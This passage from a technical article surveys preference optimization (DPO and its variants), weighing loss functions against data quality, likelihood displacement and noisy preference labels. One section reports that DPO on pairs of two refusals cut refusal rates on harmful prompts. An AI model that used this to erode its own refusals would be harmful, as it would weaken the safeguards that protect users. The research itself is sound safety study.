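| ORPO (a dataset, not the loss) | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |

Scores on individual benchmarks changed more than the averages did. Training Llama on Code-Preference-Pairs raised its score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9% to 70.7%, the best of the five. It also lowered the score on a set of school science questions from 55.0% to 45.1%. With such a narrow dataset, the average depends heavily on how many benchmarks involve code.

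To look for bad labels, Djuhera and colleagues scored every pair with a separate reward model. In four of the five datasets, it agreed with the recorded choice in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on the code data, where a bug or a missing feature makes the worse answer easier to spot. A reward model makes mistakes too, so not every disagreement is a wrong label. Still, the 20 to 30% disagreement rate is close to the quarter of choices that Yeh and colleagues' annotators reversed when they checked Anthropic-HH by hand.

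Djuhera and colleagues then built their own mixture, UltraMix, from the five sets. They removed duplicates and kept pairs with a well-written prompt that wasn't very easy and a chosen answer that scored high enough and that the reward model also preferred. The remaining 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, raised Llama's average only slightly, from 53.96 to 54.16. Scores on code, maths and instruction following fell below TuluDPO's.

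Filtering had removed too many useful examples, so the team put some back. Adding 17,000 maths and coding pairs brought the average to 55.36. Another 3,000 pairs, mostly average-quality prompts asking for information or reasoning, brought it to 56.04. The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, yet all eight models the team tried scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher when trained on it. Most of Llama's gain came from restoring the balance of tasks, and only a tenth came from the original filter. The team revised the recipe after seeing benchmark scores and then reported results on the same benchmarks, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other tests.

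### Why the two spreads are not comparable

On Llama 3.1 8B, the best loss beats the worst by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, while the best dataset beats the worst by 3.8 points on the benchmark average for a model of the same size. Read literally, these figures would mean that the loss matters twice as much as the data.

But the two scales measure different things. The win rate depends on a judge model's judgments, so it can change a lot when a model's style changes. The average is mostly accuracy on tests of knowledge and skill, which preference training barely improves or worsens. The best loss added 18 points to the SFT model's win rate, while the best of the five datasets added 3.9 points to the average.

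Dividing by those gains reverses the conclusion. The worst loss achieved 59% of the best loss's improvement, while the worst dataset achieved 2% of the best dataset's improvement. This measure isn't stable either, since the worst dataset achieved 16% on Qwen. Both spreads also depend on which losses and datasets the researchers included. Leaving out ASFT shrinks the spread for losses, and adding a dataset with random labels would let researchers widen the spread for data as much as they wanted.

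The datasets differ in size as well as quality. TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs, over four times as many as the version of UltraFeedback used in the eight-loss experiment. Some of its lead may come from having more pairs, although the UltraMix results show that size isn't the only factor.

Djuhera and colleagues held DPO's settings constant so that only the data would vary, but a setting that suits one dataset can be poor for another. A dataset can look bad at the wrong $\beta$, just as SimPO can. DPO's best $\beta$ ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 across the models and tasks that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried.

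### Varying both in one experiment

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct comparison that year in *Less Data, Better Alignment*. They varied both the loss and the data on Mistral 7B and used the same tests throughout. With prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, four losses gave scores between 7.08 and 7.42 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The team then varied the data while keeping one of those losses, KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Scores ranged from 7.10, for a random sample of the model's own answers, to 7.50, for 1,871 answers that several AI evaluators had agreed on.

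The two ranges on MT-Bench are almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.40. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, scores varied by 0.9 points across losses and 4.5 points across datasets. That is evidence that the data matter more, but all the losses used the same learning rate. Three of the four lowered the model's MT-Bench score from the 7.41 it had before this training, which suggests that the settings didn't suit them. The selected answers also came from the model itself, so changing the data meant using both better labels and on-policy answers. Yao and colleagues tried other losses on the selected data, but with unequal numbers of examples.

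A full experiment would train a model with every combination of several losses and several datasets. The score for loss $i$ on dataset $j$ then breaks down into

$$S_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ the effect of the loss, $b_j$ the effect of the data, and $c_{ij}$ the interaction, meaning whatever is particular to that combination. For the comparison to be fair, all the runs need the same SFT model and the same number of pairs. Each combination needs its own search for the best $\beta$ and learning rate, with the same budget, and several repeats to measure the noise. The tests should include some with checkable answers and some with a judge that had no part in selecting the data.

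The interaction between data quality and loss could be the most useful result. If DPO scored 25 on a poor dataset and 27 on a good one, while a pointwise loss scored 18 and 26, better data would add 2 points with DPO and 8 with the pointwise loss. Switching from the pointwise loss to DPO would add 7 points on the poor data and 1 on the good data. In that case, there would be no general answer to whether data or loss matters more.

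The experiment would also test whether prompt-specific bias explains why pointwise losses do worse than pairwise ones. If a developer chose pairs so that the answers to every prompt had about the same average quality, the two should perform about equally well. If pointwise losses still did worse, the gap would probably have another cause.

No team appears to have run the full grid as of December 2026, though the compute required is not prohibitive. Testing four losses on five datasets, with 24 settings for each combination, would take 480 runs, and repeating the best setting for each combination twice would add 40. At the one to two GPU-days per run that Gorbatovski and colleagues needed, the total would be about 500 to 1,000 GPU-days. They used 651 GPU-days on the losses alone. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, needed about 3,500 runs to compare 17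 algorithms at a single model size.

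## Should the two answers in a preference pair be alike or different?

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between two answers, so it can improve while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Take $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, both answers score 0 and the loss on the pair is 0.693. Now suppose that training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 15:

$$m = 0.1 \times (-5) - 0.1 \times (-15) = 1$$

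The loss falls to 0.313 even though the model has become about 150 times ($e^5$) less likely to write the good answer. The rejected answer has become about three million times less likely, and answers outside the pair have gained the probability that these two lost.

This is called likelihood displacement, and it undermines a common measure of success, which is whether the model orders the answers in a pair correctly. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a model can do this without writing better answers itself.

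Researchers have tried to prevent displacement by choosing pairs whose answers differ more, by changing the loss, and by using different losses for different pairs. In a few cases, they tried these methods on the same data.

### How a preference for "No" can produce "Yes"

Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to answers that are as good as the chosen one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt.

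Training a model to prefer one of two similar answers can make the opposite answer more likely. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. Pairs with opposite meanings were safer. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of the exact token "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" became more likely instead.

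Earlier work attributed the effect to long answers, large datasets or the SFT stage before DPO. But it still occurred when models were trained on one prompt with one-token answers, so neither long answers nor large datasets are necessary. It also occurred in models that had skipped SFT, and replacing DPO with IPO didn't prevent it.

The explanation that Razin and colleagues give is geometric. A language model stores a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$ and computes a hidden vector from the text so far. The token's raw score is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which changes the raw score of every token $z$ in proportion to

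$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

Suppose that token vectors were positions on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1, and that "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives 0.5, which points towards agreement. A training step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −0.75, "No" by −0.5 and "Yes" by +0.5. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both. Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions and also change during training. Still, subtracting two similar vectors removes most of what they share, and the remainder can point towards something unrelated to the preferred answer or opposite to it.

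For longer answers, the hidden vectors matter as well. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of likeness from them, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}, \quad H_l = \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden vector that the model computes from the prompt and the answer's first $k-1$ tokens. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. If $H_w$ is $(3,1)$, a rejected answer at $(3,0)$ gives a score of −1 and one at $(0,3)$ gives −7, so the theory predicts that the first will cause more displacement.

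To test the score, the team trained separate models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken from five points in the range of scores. The chosen answers gained probability when the model trained on the lowest-scoring pairs, but lost more probability as the score rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

### When two refusals teach a model to comply

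Razin and colleagues then found the "No" and "Never" problem in safety training. They took chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B that already refused most harmful requests, and had each model write two answers to unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

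DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models were being trained only to refuse, so the drop was not the trade of refusals for helpfulness that is common in safety training.

Adding an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model for reproducing the chosen answers, prevented the drop. Training with ordinary DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores raised refusals further. This filter used scores normalized for answer length, because the plain score tends to be high whenever the rejected answer is long. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again.

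The filter probably did better because it kept pairs with low scores, which tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal and so differed in the behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. The SFT term raises the probability of the chosen refusals, but when both answers are refusals, the DPO term still pushes the model away from the rejected one. The loss therefore has to counteract a harmful signal that the filter removes. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered refusal rates.

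Razin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes the change at a single moment in training and treats the hidden vectors as if training could adjust each one freely. They don't claim that displacement is usually harmful, because DPO has worked well for general chat, and they leave open whether a CHES filter would help there.

### Repairs to the loss

Several losses try to stop the chosen answer from falling. DPOP, short for DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model:

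$$m_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = m - \beta\lambda \max\!\Big(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\Big)$$

In the opening example, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 5. With $\lambda = 2$, the penalty is 1, which cancels the margin and returns the loss to 0.693. Cal-DPO instead pulls each answer's score towards a target, which is positive for the chosen answer.

DPO-Shift (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) weakens the push against the rejected answer by multiplying that answer's score by a factor $f$ below 1. With $f = 0.5$, the margin in the example shrinks from 1 to 0.25 and the loss is 0.576, so lowering both answers' scores reduces the loss much less. Yang and colleagues prove that the effect on the chosen answer depends on whether the two answers' gradients point the same way. They did in 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs, and in some of those pairs the two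 answers are nearly identical. In one, the chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". The model orders fewer pairs correctly when $f$ is smaller, so Yang and colleagues recommend a value close to 1.

More repairs appeared in 2026. *Gradient-Gated DPO* also weakens the rejected answer's effect on the update, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the penalty that DPO is derived from.

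In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), Pang, Zhu and colleagues compared some of these losses with filters on a general chat task. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates (%) for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | What changes | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO | – | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| DPOP | loss | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Cal-DPO | loss | 4.6 | 7.5 |
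| DPO with an SFT term | loss | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| CHES filter, keeping 90% | data | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| CHES filter, keeping 50% | data | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| SelectiveDPO | data | 8.9 | 30.4 |
| MixDPO | both | 14.4 | 36.7 |

The three repaired losses and the CHES filter all did worse than plain DPO. This would be expected if displacement is mostly harmless in chat, because preventing it restricts the model or discards data for little benefit. The same SFT term that protected refusals in the safety experiment lowered performance by five points here.

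The comparison puts both kinds of fix at a disadvantage, though. Pang and colleagues kept at least half of the pairs, whereas the CHES filter in the safety experiment stopped working when it kept more than 15%. They also don't mention tuning the repaired losses separately, and Cal-DPO came much closer to DPO when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both.

### Keeping the hard pairs

Gao and colleagues filter out difficult pairs with a method called SelectiveDPO. They train DPO models on random halves of the data and measure each pair's loss under models that did not train on it. For UltraFeedback, they keep the half of the pairs with the lowest loss.

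Gao and colleagues found that swapping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, which suggests that the hard pairs are not simply mislabelled. Changing the learning rate did not help either. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs, and the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A pair that harms a small model may therefore be useful to a larger one.

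In Pang and colleagues' comparison on Llama, SelectiveDPO nearly doubled DPO's raw win rate but scored slightly lower than DPO after correcting for length, so much of its apparent gain may have come from longer answers. On Mistral 7B, it also trailed DPO on the length-controlled measure, 3.9% to 5.1%.

Pang and colleagues' own method, MixDPO, keeps the hard pairs but changes their loss. A pair counts as hard if the dataset's ratings of its two answers differ by less than 0.5, as they do in 7,387 of the roughly 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The model first trains with DPO on the other pairs, starting with the easiest, and then with SFT on the chosen answers of the hard pairs. Because SFT doesn't use the rejected answer, there is no margin between the two answers that training could widen by making both less likely.

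MixDPO's length-controlled win rate is five points above DPO's on Llama and 2.5 points above it on Mistral. But on ArenaHard, the Llama model trained with MixDPO won only 16.6% of comparisons, against 20.4% for DPO. The gain is also fragile. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, well below DPO. When Pang and colleagues made a smaller change, swapping the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, the rate fell to 8.7%. A method that needs exactly the right tenth of the data is hard to rely on, especially since 0.5 was the best of three thresholds on the same benchmark used for the headline result.

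Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also object that filtering discards useful comparisons. Their method, ComPO, uses ordinary preference losses for clear pairs and a different update for pairs whose answers the reference model finds about equally likely. To compute this update, ComPO makes small random changes to the model's output layer, records whether each change makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines these yes-or-no results. A change that makes both answers less likely doesn't count as a success, so the update avoids this shortcut, which DPO's loss allows. The paper reports higher length-controlled win rates than existing methods across several model families.

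### Alike in what respect?

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two answers should differ as little as possible, which seems to contradict the CHES results. If the answers differ in length, tone, structure and accuracy, training cannot isolate the difference that made one of them better.

CLAIR uses the model's own answer as the rejected one and has a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, revise it with minimal changes to produce the chosen one. In one example, the revision corrects the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three and keeps the answer's outline. In a second dataset, used as a control, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch. The two answers shared 43% of their tokens on average in the revised pairs, compared with 24% in the control pairs. For a third dataset, GPT-4 Turbo judged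 pairs of the model's own answers. A fourth used other models' answers and existing judgments from UltraFeedback.

The team also proposed two losses that control the direction in which each answer moves. Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the chosen and rejected answers' DPO scores, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

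APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected answer's probability more. It suits a model that already writes better answers than the chosen ones.

All four datasets used the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the average change in Llama 3 8B Instruct's score across 18 checkpoints, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model's score before training was 41.5%.

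| Preference pairs | DPO | SFT on chosen | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revisions (CLAIR) | −1.7 | −0.9 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
| New answers from the stronger model | −6.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | −12.5 |
| Judged answers from the model itself | +0.6 | −0.9 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Judged answers from other models | −0.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in both of the first two rows, but the minimal revisions did better with DPO and with both APO losses. The best loss also depends on the pairs. APO-zero gave the best result on the revisions, while APO-down was best where other models had written the answers. APO-down makes the chosen answers less likely, which was reasonable for that dataset because about 80% of them came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct.

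This is a small version of the full grid of losses and datasets, without separate tuning for each combination. On a later version of the benchmark, training with DPO on the revisions gained 2.8 points, about the same as on the two judged datasets. APO-zero on the revisions again gained the most, 4.4 points. On AlpacaEval 2, however, training with APO-down on the model's own judged answers gave the largest gain.

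Much of the conflict with the CHES advice disappears when we distinguish the ways in which answers can be alike. Two refusals both show the behaviour that the training is meant to teach and differ mostly in wording, while an answer and its minimal revision use mostly the same words but differ in factual accuracy. The answers in a good pair should therefore be alike in everything except the quality that the developer wants to change.

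Different measures of likeness also select different pairs. Minimal revision reduces edit distance, which Razin and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of displacement. Pang and colleagues found that two answers with close ratings tended to be further apart according to a text-embedding model, although they suspect the embedding model is at fault. "Similar", "difficult" and "small-margin" pairs are not interchangeable, so advice about one group need not apply to another.

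Some of the conflict may be real. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that during DPO training, the scores of held-out answers first behaved as they do under APO-zero, then moved towards the low scores typical of APO-down. If minimal revisions do cause displacement under DPO, that would explain why those revisions worked best with a loss that pushes the chosen answer up. Changing the data would then be useful only if the objective were changed too. Computing CHES scores for the revised pairs would test this with a single pass through the data, but neither paper reports doing so.

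### How good does the chosen answer have to be?

Two answers can differ in the right way and still both be poor. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, then trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on different pairings of these answers.

In experiments on UltraFeedback prompts, varying the rejected answer while keeping the best answer as the chosen one produced length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 between 33.6% and 36.5%. Improving the chosen answer while keeping the worst answer as the rejected one raised win rates from 25.8% to 36.5%.

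The second test also widens the gap between the answers, so Pan and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, but widening the gap without changing the chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

They explain this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions from which the dataset's chosen and rejected answers come, and the two answers are independent draws, then

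$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected answers from the reference model, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$. The trained model then imitates the chosen answers, so we shouldn't expect its answers to be much better than those.

At the values of $\beta$ that developers normally use, the same formula lets the model go well past the chosen answers in the direction in which they differ from the rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, so an answer that is 1.5 times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones is boosted by a factor of about 58.

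Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on answers with different numbers of bold section headings. Before this training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, as the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO on the same pairs with the preference reversed lowered it to 1.1.

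They hypothesize that the difference in quality within a pair can improve a model even if both answers are worse than its own. To test this at scale, they trained the same Tülu 3 checkpoint that Pan and colleagues used. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote all the chosen answers and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote all the rejected ones, so nobody had to judge the pairs. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's own preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o's ratings. The Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 57.5.

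Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier (the student) that learns from two weaker ones (the teachers). The update follows the difference between the two teachers, which points in the right direction whenever the teacher whose answers are preferred is the more accurate one. In high dimensions, the teachers' remaining errors are mostly unrelated to the student's, so they seldom reinforce the student's errors.

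The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Geng and colleagues trained on 21 combinations of Qwen models and found that a wider quality gap helped only up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale. If most of Pan and colleagues' gaps were already larger than that, widening them would have done little.

Geng and colleagues also found that the gain was smaller when the chosen answers were much worse than the model's own. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answers, the average reached only 59.3. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the model's own, improving them further made little difference. Some of the improvement that Pan and colleagues measured may therefore come from improving chosen answers that had been too weak.

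That can't be the whole explanation, because the weak pairs did about as well on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark that Pan and colleagues emphasise. Training on the weak pairs raised the model's score from 12.2% to 36.1%, and Pan and colleagues' best pairs reached 36.5%. However, Geng and colleagues had about six times as many prompts, and quantity may have made up for some of the difference in quality.

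Training on pairs with a positive quality gap can still make a model worse, as it did with two of the 21 datasets. In both, the largest Qwen model (72 billion parameters) wrote the chosen answers and smaller versions (32 or 14 billion) wrote the rejected ones. During training, the 8-billion-parameter model became less likely to produce either answer. Since both answers were much better than anything it would normally write, Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching it to avoid good answers. A loss that keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling might make such pairs useful, but the researchers leave open how the quality gap interacts with the choice of algorithm.

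## Is it better to clean noisy preference labels or to use a loss that tolerates them?

Even a well-matched pair trains the model toward the worse answer if its label marks that answer as better. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of wrong labels in preference data at 20 to 40%. A developer can look for these labels and remove or flip them, or keep every pair and train with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

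Researchers call preference labels noisy for several different reasons. An annotator may click the wrong button, which can happen on any pair. Annotators may share a bias, such as a taste for long answers, so that their errors all favor the same kind of response. Annotators may also want different things, in which case there is no error to correct. Yeh and colleagues traced the disagreements among their annotators and found that mislabelling accounted for only 2% of them.

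The standard noise-tolerant losses assume random errors at a single known rate. Cleaning relies on a judge, usually another model, to tell which labels are wrong, so it can correct a bias that annotators share only if the judge doesn't share it too. Neither approach easily handles real disagreement among annotators.

Gao, Alon and Metzler tested how much the type of noise matters. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used DPO to train a smaller model on summaries and dialogue. They flipped labels at random in one version of the data, flipped them more often when the two answers had similar scores in another, and had an inaccurate copy of the reward model choose the labels in a third. At the same error rate, all three types of noise harmed the trained model about equally. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten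 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

The remedy depended on the type of noise. Dropping pairs with similar scores helped with the second and third types, even though the best threshold removed over half the data. It did not help with randomly flipped labels, which affect clear pairs as often as close ones. Raising the KL penalty did not help with any of these types of noise.

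That filter failed on randomly flipped labels because it measured only how far apart the two answers were. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists this failure among the filter's drawbacks. The filter also needs a second model to score the answers. A judge that compares its own choice with the recorded label can catch a random flip when one answer is clearly better.

### Finding suspect pairs, then removing or flipping them

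Most cleaning methods flag suspect pairs, then remove them or swap their labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods on four datasets: Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF (answers to harmful prompts) and HelpSteer2. In their main experiments, they trained Llama 3 8B with SFT and then DPO.

Some methods used GPT-4o to score both answers and flagged a pair if the rejected answer scored higher. Others used a committee of six public reward models and flagged a pair when most or all of them disagreed with the label. The "reward gap" method trained eight models on the dataset itself and flagged the pairs with the smallest average margin. Other methods ignored the labels and selected pairs by other signs of quality, such as how many topics and tasks the prompt involved.

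The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained models' answers. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
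| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that most of the committee disputed gave the highest score on all four datasets, and no other method beat leaving the data uncleaned on all four. Across all 13 methods, cleaning lowered the score in 30 of 52 cases, so a poorly chosen method can easily be worse than not cleaning.

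Five of the detection methods had one version that removed flagged pairs and another that flipped their labels, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. To see why, Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any information about the product. Flipping the label doesn't fix a bad prompt, and it introduces an error whenever the original label was right.

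The committee probably beat GPT-4o for a related reason. When both answers are harmful, a single judge has to pick one, so about half the time it agrees with the recorded label and the pair stays in the dataset. Yeh and Li found that committees tended to disagree on such pairs and were more likely to remove them.

The winning method also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and preference loss, and in 15 of 20 combinations of dataset and starting model. One result on PKU-SafeRLHF is hard to explain. Removing the pairs that the whole committee disputed roughly halved the score, while removing a larger set that included those pairs raised it by a third. Something other than the number of wrong labels must have affected these runs.

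### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Conservative DPO smooths the labels, while robust DPO is designed to undo the effect of flipped labels on average. Suppose that 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that random errors flip 20% of the labels, so that 74% of them favour A. With unlimited data, DPO learns a 74% preference for A. Conservative DPO set to a 20% error rate learns 64%, and robust DPO with the same setting recovers the true 90%.

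In this example, conservative DPO ends up further from the truth than plain DPO, although *PORT* (2026) describes it as provably robust. In practice, it helps by discouraging very large margins, which limits how firmly a model memorises wrong labels.

Robust DPO depends on being given the right error rate. If the rate is set to 10% in the same example, the model learns a preference of 80%. At 30%, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows the rate, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation. They report that robust DPO held up better than DPO and conservative DPO under heavy noise, on Anthropic-HH and on a task of writing film reviews with a given sentiment.

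Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels doesn't change which answer comes out ahead in the example. Liang and colleagues prove this more generally for DPO. A flip rate of $\eta$ multiplies the learned preference's distance from 50% by $1-2\eta$, but the preference stays on the same side of 50%. Random noise therefore does harm mainly when there are too few pairs to average it out.

Im and Li work out how many pairs are enough in a simplified setting. Each prompt has two possible one-token answers, and the model's internal vectors for the prompts form two clusters, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are tight and well separated, the error rate on new pairs stays close to zero until nearly half the labels are wrong. If they are loose, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to

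$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2 (1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate and $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. Halving $\gamma$ therefore requires about four times as many pairs.

Experiments with DPO, IPO and SLiC followed the same pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two clusters were more than three times as far apart for statements about willingness to trade with agents one can't communicate with as for statements about wanting to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the trading statements also held up under more noise. In the instruction-tuned version, the clusters were better separated for both behaviours, and accuracy was more robust to noise on both. Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-tolerant loss only where it is poor, but they did not test such losses.

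Newer losses drop the assumption that every label is equally doubtful. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a flip probability for each pair. A pair with a 50% flip probability has no effect on training, and above 50% the update can reverse direction, so the loss itself can filter and relabel. ROPO, Liang and colleagues' method, reduces the influence of pairs that the model scores as very likely mislabelled. DPO gives such a pair a weight close to 1, its maximum, while ROPO's weight falls to about 0.33 when the parameter controlling this effect is 10.

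ROPO also drops the pairs with the highest loss and samples new answers to their prompts. Liang and colleagues argue that filtering by DPO's own loss would work badly. With 30% noise and true preferences of 60%, a model must be within four percentage points of the best solution before its loss reliably separates clean labels from flipped ones. With 40% artificial noise, ROPO's win rate fell by at most 4% on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Because ROPO changes both the data and the loss, this result doesn't show which change limited the drop.

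Some losses called robust do almost the opposite of ROPO. They train against the worst plausible version of the data, which can mean giving more weight to high-loss pairs. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) found that two such losses worked best with mild reweighting. Stronger reweighting made the model worse at ranking answers, even when all the labels were clean. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its own version beat DPO and an earlier robust loss under heavy noise.

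Much of this evidence comes from labels that researchers flipped at random, which is the easiest case for these losses. It is weak evidence of how well they would work with annotators who all prefer longer answers.

### Comparing the two on the same data

Yeh and Li's benchmark is close to a direct comparison because they trained the same model with DPO and robust DPO, on both the original data and the data cleaned by committee majority. The table again shows average reward.

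| Loss | Data | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | original | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Robust DPO | original | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| DPO | cleaned | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Robust DPO | cleaned | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

On every dataset, cleaning improved results and switching from DPO to robust DPO worsened them. On three of the four datasets, cleaning helped robust DPO about as much as it helped DPO, which suggests that robust DPO had not already dealt with the problems the committee found. This fits what Yeh and Li saw in the flagged pairs, since correcting for flipped labels can't improve a bad prompt.

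However, the comparison is unfair to the loss in two ways. Yeh and Li list one set of training settings for all the preference losses, and robust DPO is sensitive to its error-rate setting. They also used the cleaned data in the SFT stage, where the model imitates the chosen answers, so cleaning could improve both training stages while robust DPO could improve only the second. Until someone repeats the comparison with a shared SFT model and separate tuning, the results favour cleaning with a good committee, but they don't show that noise-tolerant losses are useless.

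### Selecting pairs by how useful they are

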